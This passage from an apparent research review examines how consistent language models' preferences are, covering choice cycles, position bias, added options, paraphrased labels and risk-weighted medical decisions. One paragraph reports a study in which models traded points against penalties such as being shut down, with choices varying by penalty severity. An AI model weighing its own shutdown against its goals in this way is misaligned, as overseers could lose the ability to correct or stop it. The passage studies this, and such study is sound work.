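| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the full-sized one, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and weaker model, scored 60.0%. Reasoning raised the pass rate for five of the six models in the table. In the GPT-5.4 family it also reduced the share of curves with a significant trend, so flatter curves may explain part of the gain. The base version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest score, 10.1%, but Ajayi and colleagues scored it from its token probabilities, where even a tiny fall is visible, so its result is not comparable with the others.

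Ajayi and colleagues also found the lowest pass rates on religion and personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) also varied the intensity of an option. The models played a game in which earning the most points brought a penalty, such as being shut down. In 23 of 48 combinations of model and scenario, the model's choices depended significantly on how severe the penalty was. The choices in the other 25 may still be consistent, because a model that takes the points whatever the penalty has a stable preference.

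### Medical decisions

Having an ordering over options is a fairly weak requirement for a chooser who doesn't know what will happen. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models weigh risks consistently. They gave Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5 descriptions of patients, and asked each model to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. Each model also separately stated the probability that the patient had the disease. The researchers then estimated which penalties for a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral would best explain the decisions.

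Suppose a model acts as if a missed case has a loss of 4, a false alarm a loss of 1 and a deferral a loss of 0.5. It should rule out the disease when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50%, and defer in between. Ruling it out at 20% has an expected loss of 0.8, more than the 0.5 for deferring, so that decision would count as inconsistent.

Between 61% and 82% of the models' decisions were consistent in this sense. When the prompt included the probability that the model had stated earlier, 85% to 100% were. Many of the original failures may therefore have occurred because models didn't use the probabilities they stated. However, including the probability also made the models defer less. Models were poor at describing their own costs, and the costs they stated explained only 24% to 60% of their decisions. Yamin and colleagues call the models' consistency "substantial but imperfect".

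This score resembles the Houtman-Maks index because it is the share of choices that a single objective explains. But the objective must follow a formula with three costs, and the researchers chose those costs by statistical likelihood, so different costs might explain more choices. The score also isn't compared with what random choices would achieve. In some settings models deferred almost every time, and a very low cost of deferral fully explains the choices of a model that always defers.

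The studies seem to disagree about whether models are coherent, but they count different things as failures:

| Study | Options | What counts as a failure | How common it was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Utility Engineering* | descriptions of the world | a cycle of three averaged choices | under 1% of triads for the largest models |
| Wang and colleagues | questions and tasks | a cycle of three choices, with position bias included | less common in more capable models |
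| Ajayi and colleagues | better and worse versions of a statement | any fall in a seven-step curve | 20% to 75% of curves, leaving out the base model |
| Yamin and colleagues | diagnose, rule out or defer | a decision that doesn't minimise expected cost | 18% to 39% of decisions |

A model could meet the standard in the first row and still often fail the other tests. For a company choosing among drafts, the more worrying result on texts comes from the ladder test, because it suggests that improving a draft sometimes makes a model less likely to pick it.

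### How often position decides

Wang and colleagues' data include a separate estimate of position bias for each model, expressed on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B gave the first option a lead of 964 points, so it would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks 257 times as often as the second. The direction of the bias can also change with the material. Mistral Large favoured the second question by 244 points but the first professional task by 716.

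Models that reason before answering had less bias on average, about 94 points on the questions and 101 on the tasks, compared with 230 and 417 for the others. Buchanan and Foster found the opposite when they had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing between portfolios. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first had about the same effect as an extra 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning, and about 14 points with it. The bias also grew for the other three, though Qwen 3 8B switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Wang and colleagues compared different models, some of them trained to reason, whereas Buchanan and Foster only changed the prompt.

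Position matters most when the options are close. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open-weight models each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often the model chose the same slot both times:

| Pair of portfolios | Average strength of preference (log-odds) | Choices decided by position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One plainly better | 6.1 | 0% |
| Higher return against lower risk | 4.2 | 14% |
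| About equal in value | 1.8 | 42% |

The share in the last row ranged from 27% for Gemma 2 9B to 59% for Llama 3.1 70B. Drafts that one model writes in reply to the same customer are likely to be similar in quality, so the last row is probably the best guide to how such a model would choose among them.

Position bias could lower a deletion index even if the model's underlying preference is perfectly transitive. If position decides 42% of pairs and a researcher shows each pair once in random order, half of the answers on those pairs, or 21% of the total, go against that preference, so up to 21% of the choices might need deleting. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the answers removes this loss.

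### Adding a third portfolio

Eleven of the twelve models Buchanan and Foster tested scored at least 0.957 for transitivity on pairs. Random choice would score one half on this measure, rather than the three quarters it would score over all triads, because the measure covers only triads in which two choices already imply the third. Most models scored much lower on keeping the odds between two portfolios fixed when an inferior third was added, and scores across the twelve ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.

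However, these odds scores depend heavily on how far apart a model's token scores are. If every menu had the average score, the added portfolio would have changed the odds about fifteenfold for Gemma and less than 1.2-fold for Llama. But one extra percentage point of return multiplies the odds by about 4.4 for Gemma and only 1.04 for Llama. The added portfolio therefore shifted preferences by the equivalent of about 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma and 4.2 for Llama, so on this rough calculation Gemma was the more stable of the two, despite having the worst score.

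Buchanan and Foster found the same dependence when they trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow one utility function at different scales. The score was 0.95 at a scale of 1, 0.86 at 2 and 0.50 at 4. Multiplying all the utilities by four doesn't change which portfolio is best on any menu, so a score that falls by almost half as a result is a poor measure of ordinal consistency.

A deletion or swaps index doesn't have this problem, because it counts only changes in what the model picks. Buchanan and Foster's index doesn't show how many choices reversed.

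### Adding a label or a paraphrase

The study of the decision model Jev gives figures for both odds and choices. Rajput and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls. The label from an unrelated subject was one of five kinds that they added to the correct label and its strongest wrong rival. The table shows the results for queries to a bank:

| Added label | Typical change in odds between the original two | Probability given to the added label | Queries where the top label changed |
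| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From an unrelated subject | 1.22 times | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same set | 1.22 times | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Similar to the correct label | 1.36 times | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Similar to the wrong label | 1.38 times | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 1.68 times | 10.4% | 14.7% |

Log-odds shifted by 0.20 to 0.52 on the two main sets of queries, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 between identical calls. The odds come from contested queries, where both original labels had received at least 5% of the probability in an earlier run. The last column covers all queries. On contested queries alone, the top label changed in 14–16% of cases for ordinary additions and 31% for a paraphrase.

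Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label is the most revealing test, because theories of choice predict different results. Before the paraphrase was added, the correct label had an average probability of 0.656 on contested queries. Under Luce's rule, the paraphrase is a new option as strong as the wrong label, so the correct label should drop to about 0.49. If the chooser treats the paraphrase as the same option in different words, the correct label should stay at 0.656 and the two wordings should split the rest equally.

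The correct label dropped only to 0.640, close to the second prediction, but the two wordings didn't receive equal shares. The paraphrase received 0.124 and the original wording 0.236, although the paraphrase scored higher on a quarter of the queries. In Jev, the labels seem to compete for the same queries without being interchangeable.

The shift in odds also grows with the length of the list. With four labels, it was 0.26 in log-odds. With 255, it was 1.02 when all the extra labels were unrelated, and 0.80 when the researchers added the rest of the same set before any unrelated labels. A shift of 1 can move a probability of 0.70 to as low as 0.46 or as high as 0.86. Unrelated labels also lowered accuracy, from 85.3% with two labels to 81.4% with 255. A company that sends replies automatically when its model is at least 80% sure would have to reset that threshold each time it changed the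 list.

Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label removes almost all of this shift, which then stayed below 0.02 even with 128 labels. But picking the label with the highest "yes" probability was right 8.7 percentage points less often than choosing from a list, and with 128 labels the gap was almost 16 points. Seeing the alternatives apparently helps Jev tell similar labels apart. If each label has a fixed score for a given query, picking the highest always fits an ordering, so the yes-or-no method would get a nearly perfect Houtman-Maks or swaps index while giving worse answers.

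### Changed odds and changed choices

None of these studies reports a Houtman-Maks or swaps index for choices between texts. Most of their findings on menu dependence would not lower either index if a researcher took the model's most likely answer as its choice. For example, if a model's probability of choosing draft A falls from 0.90 to 0.75 when a third draft is added to the menu, its most likely answer is still A.

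Changes in the top choice don't always lower the index either. If Jev picks the correct label from a pair and then the added label from the menu of three, an ordering with the added label on top fits both choices. Only a switch between the original two labels is a contradiction. The published rates appear to include both kinds of change. They also include any query whose top label changed in either of two layouts, so they are upper limits on the rate of contradictions.

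The upper limit is probably close to the true figure for the unrelated label, because a label with 0.1% of the probability is hardly ever the top choice. If the top label switched between the original two on 5.6% of queries, one of the two choices on each of those queries would need deleting, or 2.8% of all choices, which gives a Houtman-Maks index of about 0.97. The swaps total would be the same, since the model passes over one better label each time. Some of these switches are noise, because the top label changed between identical calls on 1.0% of queries. A random chooser would contradict the first choice on a third of queries and have a Houtman-Maks index of 0.83.

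A change from the correct label to the paraphrase counts as a reversal only if the researcher treats the two wordings as one option, so the index depends on that choice. The 14.7% doesn't show how many of the changes were of this kind, so it can't be converted into an index without the individual answers.

Jev's task also has correct answers, and a model might be less stable when choosing between drafts of similar quality. The higher rates on contested queries are some evidence for this. A researcher could test it by adding menus of three, five and ten options to the pairs in Wang and colleagues' blocks of ten questions. A single Houtman-Maks or swaps index would then cover both cycles and menu dependence, which existing experiments on texts measure separately.
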